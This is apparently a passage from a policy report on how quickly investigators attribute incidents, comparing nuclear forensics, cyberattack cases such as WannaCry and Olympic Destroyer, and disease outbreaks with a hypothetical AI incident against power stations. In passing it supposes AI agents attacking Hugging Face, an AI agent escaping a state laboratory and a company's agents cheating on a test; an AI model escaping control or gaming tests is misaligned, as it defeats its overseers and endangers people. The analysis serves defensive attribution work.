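Laboratories play only a small part in Lieber and Press's argument. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, credits past successes to phone intercepts, informants, routine police work and tips from allies. They accuse US officials of weakening deterrence by complaining in public about gaps in nuclear forensics. The National Academies put more weight on forensics as a deterrent and as protection against "war against the wrong party", but accept that intelligence and police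 work may matter as much or more.

Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, finds the argument largely convincing but points out that it assumes a state supplied the material. An individual such as A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad, might supply it instead, or terrorists might steal it. In either case, investigators could correctly trace the material to a government that had never approved the attack. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) distinguishes in its title between the threat of a handoff and the broader threat of nuclear terrorism. Levi, in *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism*, treats deliberate transfers and security lapses as separate problems and wants states to have reasons to prevent both.

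The list of suspects can also change. The United States put North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, back on its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2017, so anyone using the sponsors list to identify suspects would now have to add at least one country.

The biggest limitation of the 97% figure in a crisis is that it counts every attack that investigators eventually attributed, however long they took. Eventual attribution may be enough to deter a calculating government, which has to fear retaliation next month as well as tomorrow, but it is much less reassuring for ministers who have to decide tonight whether to mobilise.

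### What carries over to AI

The main strengths of nuclear forensics don't carry over well to AI. Uranium and plutonium are scarce, states control nearly all the material usable in weapons, and only a few plants can produce it. Impurities and isotope ratios record part of each batch's history. A copied AI model is bit-for-bit identical to the original, so it may contain nothing that reveals who made the copy or where. A careful inventory can also detect a plutonium theft because the owner is left with less, whereas copying a model leaves the original in place.

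An attacker can also edit a log or route traffic through a third country, but cannot change the half-life of plutonium or past wind directions. On the hypothetical morning, investigators could therefore trust any single trace from the power stations less than Swedish scientists trusted their radiation readings. They would do better to check whether logs held in several countries agree, as Masson and colleagues did with readings from monitoring stations.

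Lieber and Press's short list of suspects applies to only some AI systems. A handful of companies could have trained an unreleased model with unusual abilities, but almost anyone with enough computing power could run an open-weight one. Lieber and Press prefer evidence from intercepts and informants, which helps to find people who planned an attack but would be of little use in a case like Hugging Face, where nobody had planned one. The high attribution rate for terrorism therefore does not show how often investigators would trace an accident.

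Investigators of an AI incident can work faster than nuclear investigators because they do not need to enter a fallout zone or wait for samples to cross an ocean, and they can send identical copies of the evidence to ten laboratories at once. The weeks and months in the nuclear table therefore do not indicate how long the technical work would take in an AI case. Most of the delay would probably come from finding whoever holds the relevant records and persuading them to search.

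The most useful idea to borrow from nuclear forensics is the reference collection, because the samples that model fingerprinting needs should be gathered before a crisis. Decades-old plutonium still carries signs of how a reactor produced it, but companies keep replacing their models, so a collection of model samples would need constant updating. It would also need samples from unreleased models, which developers would have to agree to provide beforehand.

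An international collection would be even harder. The National Research Council identified three problems with one for nuclear material, all of which would also apply to AI models: countries choose whether to take part and what to share, some of their data may be false, and conflicts with a national database could make it harder to convince other governments.

Laboratories also need practice. US nuclear laboratories hold one series of exercises, Epic Shadow, twice a year, according to the NNSA, the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The international exercises would be fairly easy to adapt. Laboratories in several countries could receive the same logs, report after one hour, six hours and a day, and then compare their mistakes. Some exercises should be unannounced, as the National Academies recommend for nuclear forensics, because a laboratory with a month to prepare will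 seem faster than it would be in a real emergency.

Such exercises should include the people who control access to evidence. The National Academies' committee heard several times that "the walls would come down" between agencies after a nuclear attack. It called this assumption a mistake unless the agencies had already set up and tested ways to share classified data. AI companies and governments could make the same mistake about sharing customer logs.

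All this is hard to fund because the laboratories would be idle most of the time. One US nuclear official complained that everyone wanted to buy wine by the glass, but nobody wanted to pay for the winery. The Department of Homeland Security stopped recruiting for a nuclear forensics fellowship in 2015, partly because a single graduate had failed to find a job in the programme.

In 1949 Washington asked Britain for special flights while the radioactive air was still on its way, before US officials were certain that there had been a test. Companies delete logs on their own schedules, so on the hypothetical morning governments could likewise take the easier step of asking providers and one another to preserve records at once, without saying whom they suspect.

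## How long does it take to attribute a cyberattack?

Cyberattacks are a closer comparison for an AI incident than nuclear explosions, because the evidence is digital and companies hold much of it and will soon delete it. Governments have also accused one another of cyberattacks often enough to leave a record of how long attribution takes. Among the cases below, the fastest public accusation came after four days and the slowest after ten years. In several, analysts had a likely culprit within about a month, and governments spent the rest of the time strengthening the evidence, consulting allies and deciding whether to say anything.

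### The machine, the person and the party responsible

Lin points out in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* that people who ask who carried out a cyberattack may want to know which machine it came from, who was operating that machine, or who was ultimately responsible.

In Lin's example, a man called George breaks into a US military computer in San Francisco. George is in Greece, but the attack comes through a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84 and not to blame. George is a Chinese citizen and belongs to a Russian crime group. The head of that group recently had dinner with a friend in the FSB, a Russian security service, who mentioned having problems with something at the San Francisco facility, but they did not talk about hacking.

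Investigators can find Karen's computer fairly easily because it connected directly to the target. To learn that it is Karen's, they need records from an internet provider, which may keep them only briefly. The trail then leads abroad, where they may need another government's permission to follow it. Once they reach the computer in Greece, they still have to show that George was using it and find out who, if anyone, he was working for. Greece, China, Russia and the crime group are all possible answers. Lin argues that technical evidence cannot determine which is correct, because that depends on what it means for a state to be responsible.

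| What investigators look for | Useful evidence | What the answer allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The machine | Network addresses, server logs, malicious code, sensors placed in an adversary's networks beforehand | Blocking the attack |
| The person | Login records, typing rhythm, online accounts, questions asked in hacker forums | Arrest and prosecution |
| The party ultimately responsible | Intercepted orders, informants, past behaviour, political context | Punishing or deterring a state or organisation |

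On the hypothetical morning, engineers would need only the machine to start protecting the power stations, although the attacker might switch to another.

Finding the person responsible usually requires something to compare the evidence with. Typing rhythm can identify someone only if investigators already have a sample of their typing. Without one, investigators can show at most that the same person carried out two attacks. Model fingerprints have the same limitation.

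Lin accepts that governments can often attribute cyberattacks eventually. He considers it hard to do so both quickly and with high confidence, because combining many sources can take weeks or months even when skilled analysts are available. A judgement made on the first day rests on fewer sources, so it is generally less believable than a later one.

### Tactical, operational and strategic levels

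*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into three levels. At the tactical level, analysts ask how the intruders got in and what their software did. At the operational level, they combine the technical findings with other intelligence and the political context to develop competing explanations. At the strategic level, senior officials ask who was responsible and why, test the analysts' reasoning and consider a response. Uncertainty tends to grow at higher levels, because analysts can learn from code how an attack worked but rarely why someone ordered it.

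A lot of tactical evidence comes from people's habits. In 2014, US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers whose malware contacted its servers for instructions only during Shanghai business hours, and who turned this off for lunch. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky suspected that Spanish speakers had written a spying program called Careto, partly because it contained Spanish slang that a non-native speaker would be unlikely to use. A leader of the hacking group Anonymous once forgot to turn on Tor before joining a chat that the FBI had compromised, which revealed a real network address.

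Rid and Buchanan acknowledge that working hours and language are easy to fake. Investigators mainly use them to support a suspicion they already have.

Analysis at the operational level can narrow the list of suspects more sharply. Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, relied on obscure details of how those machines worked, and its makers probably had to test it on real ones. Hardly anyone except a few governments could have done that. In Moonlight Maze, a series of break-ins at US government agencies that came to light in 1998, investigators supplemented the computer evidence with intercepts and human sources. They also checked old overhead images of suspicious buildings for new communications equipment. They eventually attributed the break-ins to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

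Lin's account is more useful for deciding which answer a government needs, and Rid and Buchanan's for organising the people who look for it. In both accounts, the time available limits the quality of an attribution. Rid and Buchanan warn that political events may move faster than an investigation, so that leaders have to act on whatever their analysts have.

### From the attack to an accusation

The table below lists the first formal public attribution by a government in each of six cases. Anonymous briefings to journalists appear only in the column on analysts, because they show that someone inside a government had reached a conclusion before the government was willing to announce it.

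| Attack | Date | When analysts had an answer | First formal public attribution | Time from attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sony Pictures | 24 November 2014 | By 17 December, when officials briefed the press | 19 December 2014, United States | 25 days |
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | Early June, with moderate confidence | 27 October 2017, United Kingdom | 168 days |
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | Within four days in Ukraine; by November at the CIA | 1 July 2017, Ukraine | 4 days |
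| Viasat | 24 February 2022 | By 24 March, when US officials briefed the press | 10 May 2022, European Union, United States, United Kingdom and others | 75 days |
| German air traffic control | August 2024 | Not public; media suspected Russia shortly afterwards | December 2025, Germany | About 16 months |
| Norwegian dam | April 2025 | Not public | August 2025, Norway | About 4 months |

In the Sony case, hackers destroyed data on the film company's computers and published its emails. The US government seems to have publicly blamed North Korea within days of concluding that it was responsible. DW's *FBI formally accuses N. Korea of hacking Sony* (2014) reported the announcement, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation* sets out some of the evidence. The malicious software shared lines of code, encryption methods and deletion methods with earlier North Korean programs.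 It also contained network addresses that had been in contact with known North Korean systems, and the tools resembled those used against South Korean banks and broadcasters the year before.

All of this depended on records of previous attacks, so an attacker with no history would have been much harder to identify in 25 days. Sony also reported the intrusion within hours, which the FBI said helped its investigators. Lin recounts that some security experts still found the published evidence weak and suspected a disgruntled employee.

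NotPetya was a destructive program that started in Ukraine and spread around the world. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, accused Russian security services four days after the attack, according to the Kyiv Post. Fortune's *Ukraine Blames Russian Security Services for Recent Cyber Attack* (2017) reports that the SBU said they had wanted to destroy data and spread panic. The SBU blamed them because, it said, the same hackers had attacked Ukraine's power grid in December 2016, according to DW's *Ukraine* (2017). The Kremlin called the accusation unfounded.

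The SBU was right about Russia. Britain and the United States made the same accusation in February 2018, and US prosecutors later charged six Russian military intelligence officers. But Ukraine had been in conflict with Russia since 2014 and had little to lose diplomatically by accusing it. A government that needed the suspect's cooperation would have had more reason to wait. One correct answer in four days is also weak evidence of how often such quick answers are correct.

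*Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, 2026) describes the two most recent cases. In Norway, hackers opened the floodgates of a dam and released water for several hours before anyone noticed, though nobody was hurt. The head of Norway's police security service blamed pro-Russian hackers in August. The German government took much longer to accuse Russian military intelligence of breaking into Germany's air traffic control company, and did so on the same day it accused Russia of interfering in a German election.

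Specialists can agree on which country was behind an attack and still disagree on which organisation carried it out. In December 2025, defenders stopped an attack on Poland's energy system. Bendiek and colleagues link it to Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence, but Poland's national cyber response team connected the attackers' servers to a different group, which Western governments have linked to the FSB. This disagreement would matter much more to a prosecutor than to a government deciding whether to confront Russia.

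These are famous cases, so they may not be typical. EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker*, which draws on a European database of cyber incidents, finds that most attributions come within four months of the start of an incident, but some take 50 months or longer. These attributions include reports by security companies and claims of responsibility by the hackers themselves. Official accusations and criminal charges tend to take longer. The average time has been falling, but these figures provide no evidence that governments usually name a culprit within hours.

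### Why governments waited

The WannaCry attack has the best public record of what happened between an analyst's conclusion and a government's announcement. WannaCry locked files on hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment to release them. According to The Hill's *WH*, security researchers found links to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, almost immediately.

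The NSA completed an internal assessment about four weeks after the WannaCry outbreak. It concluded with "moderate confidence" that North Korea's spy agency was behind the attack, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Concord Monitor (2017). The analysts relied on the hackers' methods and targets, on network addresses in China that the North Korean agency had used before, and on an early version of WannaCry that had turned up in a bank. According to guidelines that Lin quotes, moderate confidence generally means that information is plausible and from credible sources but not corroborated enough for a firmer judgement.

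Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had also linked the attack to Lazarus by mid-June, as The Washington Times (2017) reported. The British government did not name North Korea until 27 October, when the security minister told the BBC that officials were "as sure as possible" that it was responsible (Digital Health, *Britain ‘as sure as possible’ that North Korea perpetrated WannaCry cyber-attack*, 2017). The United States named North Korea on 18 December, more than six months after the NSA's assessment.

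Not all of that time was political delay. Tom Bossert, the White House homeland security adviser, said that a mistaken accusation would have harmed national security more than a quick one would have helped it. CBS News' *White House says WannaCry attack was carried out by North Korea* reports that Canada, New Zealand and Japan had seen the US analysis and agreed with it. Bossert also mentioned intelligence that Kim Jong Un had ordered the attack, and press accounts of the June assessment do not mention that intelligence. The public record does not show how many of the six months went into finding better evidence and how many into persuading allies.

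Even after the accusation, people disagreed about what North Korea had wanted. The NSA thought the hackers were trying to raise money. Bossert suspected they wanted to cause havoc, since victims who paid did not get their files back. Jake Williams, a security expert who had studied the code closely, was convinced WannaCry had escaped by accident during testing. Governments therefore agreed on a culprit without settling whether the release was deliberate. They would have the same difficulty with an AI agent that escaped from a state laboratory.

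Some attacks put governments under more pressure to speak. The German foreign policy institute SWP (2024) notes that governments have concentrated on publicly attributing sabotage, possibly because people can see its effects. The Viasat attack cut off satellite internet connections in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe as the Russian invasion began. Within a month, US officials told journalists that Russian military intelligence was responsible, but the United States and its allies took another 47 days to say so formally. EuRepoC finds that joint statements by states are exceptionally rare, so a government that insists on one may have to wait even longer.

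### Wrong suspects and planted evidence

In February 1998, intruders broke into US Air Force and Navy computers while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Some of the traffic passed through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. Senior Pentagon officials feared that Iraq was trying to disrupt the deployment. The FBI got court orders to monitor the intruders' connections and traced them to two teenagers in California, who had been learning from an 18-year-old in Israel. The FBI searched the California teenagers' homes about three weeks after the first alarm.

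The investigation, called Solar Sunrise, corrected two errors. Officials had treated a machine the attack had passed through as a clue to who was responsible, and they had thought an Iraqi attack likely because of the military crisis. Rid and Buchanan warn that analysts may interpret evidence to fit what they expect. Nobody had framed Iraq, and the teenagers' attack coincided with the crisis by chance.

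The hackers who took the French broadcaster TV5Monde's channels off the air on 8 April 2015 tried to put the blame on someone else. They posted Islamic State propaganda on its social media accounts under the name Cyber Caliphate. Islamist gunmen had murdered staff at the magazine Charlie Hebdo in Paris three months earlier, so the claim was easy to believe, and French prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation.

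By June, investigators suspected APT28, a hacking group within Russian military intelligence. The security company FireEye had found that the Cyber Caliphate's website used the same block of network addresses as APT28. The attackers had publicly displayed jihadist slogans but apparently had not disguised their servers. The French government did not formally blame APT28 until April 2025, ten years after the attack.

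The makers of Olympic Destroyer took more trouble to disguise its origin. It disabled computers at the Winter Olympics in South Korea during the opening ceremony on 9 February 2018. Researchers found code resembling the work of North Korean and Chinese groups. Kaspersky's automatic comparison matched one part of the program perfectly to software by Lazarus and to nothing else in Kaspersky's collection.

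The matching part was a header that Microsoft's programming tools add to a program to show which versions of the tools the programmer used. Kaspersky's researchers became suspicious because other details of the attack did not fit Lazarus. They compared the header with the rest of the program and found that the header listed a version of the tools too old to have produced the code. Somebody had copied the header from a Lazarus program. Kaspersky published this result about four weeks after the attack. US officials had already told the Washington Post that Russian military intelligence was behind the attack and had tried to make North Korea look guilty. The US brought charges in October 2020.

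Lin compares attribution to several weak radars that all detect the same target. Each may be unreliable, but if they work independently, they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same way. Suppose investigators initially think there is a 10% chance that North Korea is responsible (odds of 1 to 9), then find three clues, each four times as likely to appear if North Korea is responsible as if it is not. If the clues are independent, the odds become 64 to 9 (4 × 4 × 4 = 64), a probability of about 88%. If all three come from one copied file, they count as only one clue, and the probability is about 31%, or lower if somebody planted the file.

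In all three cases, correcting the attribution took between about two weeks and two months. The correction came from evidence the culprits had not meant anyone to see, such as a monitored connection or a detail that did not fit. A government that acted in the first days could have bombed Iraq for an attack by teenagers, or blamed North Korea for a Russian attack while the two Koreas were sending a joint team to the Olympics.

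### What AI agents change

Lin wrote that the perpetrator of a cyberattack could be a program that someone had set to run autonomously. The abstract of the version of *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* in Columbia University's Journal of International Affairs describes the perpetrator as "often a human being". If the attacker is an AI agent, there may be no human operator to identify by typing rhythm or photographs, so investigators would have to look for whoever started the agent.

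Agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face also don't take lunch breaks that could point to a time zone such as Shanghai's. If someone had to approve each major step, the pauses might still follow that person's working day. Language errors are even less reliable clues, since a model can write fluent Spanish, or bad Spanish if its operator wants to look foreign. Links like those in the Sony case may also become rarer, because an attacker whose agent writes new software each time doesn't need to reuse old code.

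Losing expertise as a clue may matter more. Analysts could exclude most suspects for Stuxnet because so few organisations had the knowledge to build it. If an AI agent can supply some of that knowledge, a sophisticated attack on a power station is weaker evidence that a state was involved. Motive could also mislead investigators. Asking who benefits can help them find a spy agency, but it would have been little help in finding a company whose AI agents were trying to cheat on a test.

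AI agents also leave traces that people do not. These include the pace and volume of their activity and, often, an account with the provider of the model they run on. In July 2025, Ukraine's cyber response team described LameHug, a malicious program that got commands from an open-weight model over the internet while it was running. The team attributed it to APT28 with moderate confidence. That year, researchers at the security company SentinelOne pointed out that such programs have to carry written instructions for the model and usually an account key. Both can help investigators, and the provider may be able to identify who used the key. But an attacker who runs the model on a private machine does not need a key, and a stolen key may lead investigators to its rightful owner instead.

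Experts disagree about which side gains more from AI. Egan and Nie warn that the US government is poor at detecting AI-enabled attacks, while Pasquini and colleagues' results with decoy servers are more promising. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) considers how AI might change dozens of features of cyber conflict, including the difficulty of quick or exact attribution. Lohn concludes that AI will improve some aspects of cyber security and hinder others, but calls the individual assessments preliminary. That caution seems right for attribution, because researchers have tested individual methods much more than whole investigations.

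### AI as a help to investigators

Defenders can use AI to search logs, as Hugging Face did, and to analyze malicious programs. Microsoft's Project Ire, announced in August 2025, is an AI system that examines unfamiliar software and decides whether it is malicious. In a test on nearly 4,000 difficult files, almost nine in ten of the files it flagged were malicious, but it flagged only about a quarter of the malicious files. Results from 2025 probably understate what current systems can do. The test also did not measure whether the system could identify who wrote the files, which is harder.

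Faster analysis would have only modestly sped up Britain's public accusation of North Korea over WannaCry. British analysts had linked the attack to Lazarus after about five weeks, but the minister made the accusation after 24. If AI had cut the analysis to an hour and the government had then waited just as long, the accusation would still have taken about 19 weeks. Faster analysis would help a government much more if it wanted to warn hospitals, block servers or question Pyongyang privately, because none of these requires a public accusation.

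Faster analysis could also produce the wrong answer sooner. An automatic comparison of Olympic Destroyer with known programs matched it perfectly to North Korea. A faster system with the same samples would have produced the same match, and someone would still have had to check whether the header belonged to the program.

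## How do investigators tell a natural outbreak from an accident or an attack?

The researchers who analyzed the Olympic Destroyer malware knew that somebody had written it, but doctors who notice a sudden rise in illness can't assume that a person caused it, because most outbreaks are natural. They have to find out what is making people ill and how it reaches them before they can usefully ask whether someone is responsible.

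### The order of an investigation

Teams often work on several of these steps at once, but the usual order is:

1. **Confirm the cases.** Laboratories identify the germ, and health officials check whether the number of cases is unusual. Ten salmonella infections in a large city may be normal for August.
2. **Define a case.** Investigators write a rule for who counts, based on symptoms, dates, places and test results.
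3. **Map the cases by time and place.** One steep peak suggests that everyone was exposed at about the same time, perhaps at a meal. Successive, growing waves suggest that people are infecting one another.
4. **Form and test hypotheses.** Investigators ask patients what they ate and where they went, then compare them with people who stayed healthy.
5. **Compare genomes.** Germs mutate as they reproduce, so two samples with nearly identical genomes probably share a recent ancestor.

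Suppose 100 people ate at the same restaurant. Of the 40 who had salad, 20 fell ill (50%), and of the 60 who did not, 3 fell ill (5%). Salad eaters were ten times as likely to get sick, which is a good reason to stop serving salad. But the numbers would look the same whether the lettuce arrived contaminated, a cook forgot to wash their hands, or someone poisoned the salad.

A case definition can also distort the results. Early in the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, a suspected case had to meet four medical criteria, but three were enough for a patient with a link to the Huanan seafood market. *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), by experts advising the World Health Organization, cites a study in which 55% of patients who fell ill before 1 January 2020 had a link to the market, compared with 8.2% of later ones. Some of that difference may come from the definition. Engineers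 investigating failed power stations could make the same mistake if they counted only plants whose logs contained a particular command and then concluded that the command had caused every failure.

The five steps don't cover intent. In 2002, the German scientists Roland Grunow and Ernst-Jürgen Finke published a system for assessing it that gives points for clues such as an unusual strain, an odd location or a political conflict that might give someone a motive. They tried it on an outbreak of tularaemia, an animal disease that people can catch, in Kosovo after the 1999 war, and judged a deliberate release unlikely. Giving points for political conflict is risky, though, because similar reasoning led Pentagon officials to suspect Iraq of the Solar Sunrise intrusions.

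The table shows how long it took to classify six outbreaks, counted from when the authorities first noticed them.

| Outbreak | Classification | What settled it | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthrax, Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Accident | An admission, then a map of the victims | 13 to 15 years |
| Salmonella, Oregon, 1984 | Attack | An accusation from inside the group, a matching sample and confessions | About a year |
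| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | Attack | The letters | Under two weeks, but nearly seven years to name a culprit |
| Cholera, Haiti, 2010 | Accident | Fieldwork and genomes | About ten months |
| *E. coli*, Germany, 2011 | No sign of intent | Restaurant records and food tracing | About three weeks to find the food |
| COVID-19, 2019 | Unsettled | | Nearly seven years so far |

### Stopping an outbreak before finding the culprit

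In September 1984, people in The Dalles, a small town in Oregon, began to fall ill with salmonella poisoning. The outbreak eventually reached 751 cases, with no deaths. Interviews with patients led investigators to salad bars in ten restaurants. The restaurants closed their salad bars later that month and the outbreak faded, although investigators didn't know how the bacteria had got into the salad bars.

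Health officials could safely act before knowing the cause because closing a salad bar works whether the cause is dirty hands or a poisoner. Doctors can also isolate and treat patients without knowing where a germ came from. Similarly, the International Health Regulations require governments to report a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, whether or not they know the source.

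The investigators in Oregon considered sabotage, but nobody had claimed responsibility and they saw no motive, so they suspected food handlers instead. A year later Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, the leader of a nearby religious commune, publicly accused former aides of the poisoning. Police then found a vial of salmonella in the commune's clinic that matched the patients' strain, and members described the plot, which was meant to win a county election by making other voters too ill to take part.

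The matching vial was strong evidence, but the police needed someone to tell them where to look. If the commune's leaders had not fallen out, the outbreak might still be blamed on poor kitchen hygiene.

### Sverdlovsk, 1979

Anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, in the spring of 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected an accident at a military laboratory and raised the matter publicly in 1980, but could not prove it. The Soviet account was plausible because livestock get anthrax and people can catch it from meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who later helped disprove the account, at first found it credible.

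Local pathologists had secretly kept tissue samples and notes from the autopsies. After the Soviet Union collapsed, these showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible. Two years later, Meselson and colleagues published a map of where the victims had been during the day on 2 April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip that ran south from the military facility to the edge of the city, in the direction the wind had blown that day. Animals had died in villages further along the same line.

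Investigators traced the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak to its source by mapping where the victims had been, a method close to the one scientists used to trace the ruthenium cloud of 2017. Most of the information for the map existed within weeks of the accident, but the Soviet government controlled access to the witnesses, hospitals and graves. Better laboratory methods in Washington would not have shortened the 13-year delay by much.

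### The anthrax letters

On 4 October 2001, three weeks after the attacks of 11 September, officials in Florida announced that a newspaper photo editor had anthrax. The US health secretary nonetheless called it an isolated case and mentioned that the patient had drunk from a stream. Within days investigators found contamination at the patient's workplace, and then letters containing anthrax powder turned up in New York and Washington. The letters infected 22 people, five of whom died.

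The letters made it obvious that this was an attack. They also praised Allah, and some people suspected al-Qaeda or Iraq. Laboratories quickly identified the Ames strain, which US defence researchers used, so suspicion moved towards American laboratories. The FBI spent years investigating the scientist Steven Hatfill, who was innocent and received a settlement worth about $5.8 million. In August 2008, it named as the culprit Bruce Ivins, an army anthrax researcher who had died by suicide days earlier as prosecutors prepared charges.

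The FBI had collected more than 1,000 samples of the Ames strain from laboratories and searched them for rare genetic variants found in the anthrax from the letters. The search led to a flask that Ivins kept. The National Research Council reviewed the science in 2011 and found the genetic results consistent with the FBI's conclusion, but not enough by themselves to establish where the anthrax had come from. It thought the FBI had not adequately examined whether the same variants could have arisen independently in another stock.

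Even a certain match would have identified only the flask. Other people had access to it, so the case against Ivins, which no court tested, also depended on his working hours, emails and behaviour. Investigators who trace an attack to a stolen AI model would have much the same problem identifying who used it.

### Haiti, 2010

Cholera broke out in Haiti in October 2010, nine months after an earthquake, and eventually killed nearly 10,000 people. Residents soon suspected a camp of United Nations peacekeepers from Nepal. Sewage from the camp had been getting into a tributary of Haiti's main river. Health organisations said early on that finding the source was not a priority, since the treatment would be the same.

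The French epidemiologist Renaud Piarroux visited Haiti that November and concluded that the first cases had appeared just downstream of the camp. In May 2011, an expert panel appointed by the UN agreed that sewage had contaminated the river and that the strain resembled ones from South Asia. But the panel blamed a "confluence of circumstances" instead of naming the peacekeepers. In August, researchers who compared genomes reported that some samples from Nepal were almost identical to those from Haiti.

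Investigators traced the source of the outbreak within ten months, but the UN took almost six years to publicly acknowledge its part, in August 2016. Its Secretary-General apologised that December. Nobody had intended any harm, but the UN still faced demands for compensation.

### The wrong cucumbers

On 19 May 2011, doctors in Hamburg alerted Germany's national public health institute to several children with kidney failure. A strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* was spreading in the north of the country. It made nearly 4,000 people ill and killed more than 50.

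Early interviews pointed to raw vegetables. On 25 May, authorities advised people in northern Germany not to eat raw tomatoes, cucumbers or lettuce. The next day, Hamburg's health minister announced that tests had found dangerous *E. coli* on cucumbers from Spain. By 31 May, further tests had shown that these bacteria were a different strain from the one in the patients.

By then, shoppers across Europe were avoiding Spanish produce, and Spanish growers estimated their losses at around €200 million a week. Russia banned vegetables from the whole EU. The outbreak cost farmers and industry a total of $1.3 billion, according to a World Health Organization fact sheet. The general warning alone would have caused much of this damage, but naming Spain on a partial match added to it without protecting anyone from the real source.

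That source was sprouts, which investigators had missed at first because only about a quarter of the patients they interviewed remembered eating any. They then used bills and photographs instead of memory to find out which dishes groups of restaurant customers had ordered, and asked the chef what was in each. Customers who had been served sprouts were about 14 times as likely to fall ill. German authorities named sprouts as the source on 10 June. A second outbreak, in France, helped European investigators trace the likely cause in early July to fenugreek seeds from Egypt.

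### COVID-19

The advisory group that wrote the COVID-19 assessment had 27 members and considered four explanations:

- **Animals infected people**, either directly from bats or through another species. The group found that most of the published scientific evidence supports this.
- **A research accident** infected someone in a laboratory or during fieldwork. The group could neither rule this out nor confirm it.
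- **Imported frozen goods** brought the virus to a market. The group found no new evidence for this.
- **A laboratory manipulated the virus**, which then escaped. The group found no scientific evidence that favoured this over natural evolution.

WHO (2025) lists three kinds of information it had requested from China but not received: hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more details about animals sold at Wuhan's markets, and information about research and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. The group had no access to original raw data from any source. WHO also asked the German and US governments for information, but had not received everything it needed when the assessment came out in June 2025.

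The missing records leave both main explanations incomplete. Nobody has found an infected animal at the market, and the closest known bat viruses are too different to be the direct source. But many early patients lived near the market. The evolutionary biologist Michael Worobey put the chance that this was a coincidence after a laboratory leak at 1 in 10,000, according to Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026). The advisory group was more cautious, because an infected person might have brought the virus to the market and nearby clinics might have supplied more of the data. The map of Sverdlovsk was easier to interpret because inhalational anthrax does not normally spread between people. When a disease does, a cluster may show where it spread well instead of where it started.

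Politics affected the group too. Three members, from China, Russia and Cambodia, asked not to be listed as authors, and a fourth resigned two weeks before publication. China's government had said in April 2025 that the work in China was finished and that the virus had arrived on frozen goods from abroad.

US intelligence agencies have not agreed on the origin of COVID-19. In 2021, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured natural exposure with low confidence, one agency favoured a laboratory incident with moderate confidence, and three could not decide. The CIA was still undecided in 2023, but in January 2025 it judged a laboratory origin more likely, with low confidence.

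More recent events have done little to settle the matter. In *COVID’s origins* (2026), 23 of the group's original members restated their position. ODNI's *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID* treats a leak as fact, but it introduces a document release and contains no new assessment. There is no evidence that Anthony Fauci, the former head of the US infectious-disease institute, approved research in China that could have produced the virus.

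The first entry in ODNI's *Document Index* (2026) is a May 2020 study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe*, an article by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, reports that Livermore thought the Wuhan Institute of Virology had the capabilities a laboratory origin would have required, but did not conclude that a leak had occurred. Kamb's *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (2026) reports that a retired CIA officer rejects ODNI's claim that it cannot release more.

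### Tracing engineered DNA to a laboratory

If investigators find that someone engineered a germ, its DNA may contain clues to who did it. Genetic engineering attribution uses a DNA sequence to estimate which laboratory it came from. Engineers can usually get the same result in many ways, and *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* (2020) describes their choices as a "methodological signature". To train software to recognise these signatures, researchers use plasmids, small rings of DNA that laboratories share through a repository called Addgene.

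Methods for tracing engineered DNA to its laboratory of origin have quickly become more accurate. Nielsen and Voigt (2018), in *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA*, identified the right laboratory 48% of the time. *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity* (2020) raised this to 70%, and Wang, Kille and colleagues (2021), in *PlasmidHawk improves lab of origin prediction of engineered plasmids using sequence alignment*, reached 76%.

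*Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2020 public competition that produced the best published figures. Teams had to match plasmids to 1,314 categories, nearly all individual laboratories. The winning team's first guess was right 81.9% of the time. Combining the four best entries raised this to 83.1%, and the combined system's top ten guesses included the right answer 95.1% of the time.

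The first guess was still wrong about one time in six, which is far too often for an accusation. The software may be more useful for clearing suspects. Crook and colleagues measured how long a list of candidates had to be to include the right one 99% of the time. For the combined system, the list had to be 177 names long, which still excluded about 87% of the categories.

The software's stated probabilities were unreliable. For three of the four winning teams, they differed from the actual success rate by an average of 23.5 percentage points. An official could not take a "90%" beside a laboratory's name literally, although the order of the names would still be informative.

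Crook and colleagues also warn that the competition differed greatly from real investigations. Addgene's collection is well organised, its plasmids are broadly similar, and the laboratories that made them are on record. The competition put all laboratories with fewer than ten plasmids into a single "unknown" category. A secret weapons programme would probably not be in the collection, and software that had to choose a known laboratory would name an innocent one. The method would have been little help in Oregon or Haiti, where nobody had engineered the bacteria.

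### Would an AI model's help leave a trace?

An AI model could help someone cause an outbreak by answering questions or by designing part of a pathogen. Answers would probably leave no trace in the pathogen. Someone who learned a technique from a chatbot could produce the same organism as someone who learned it from a colleague, and sequencing it would not show which source they used.

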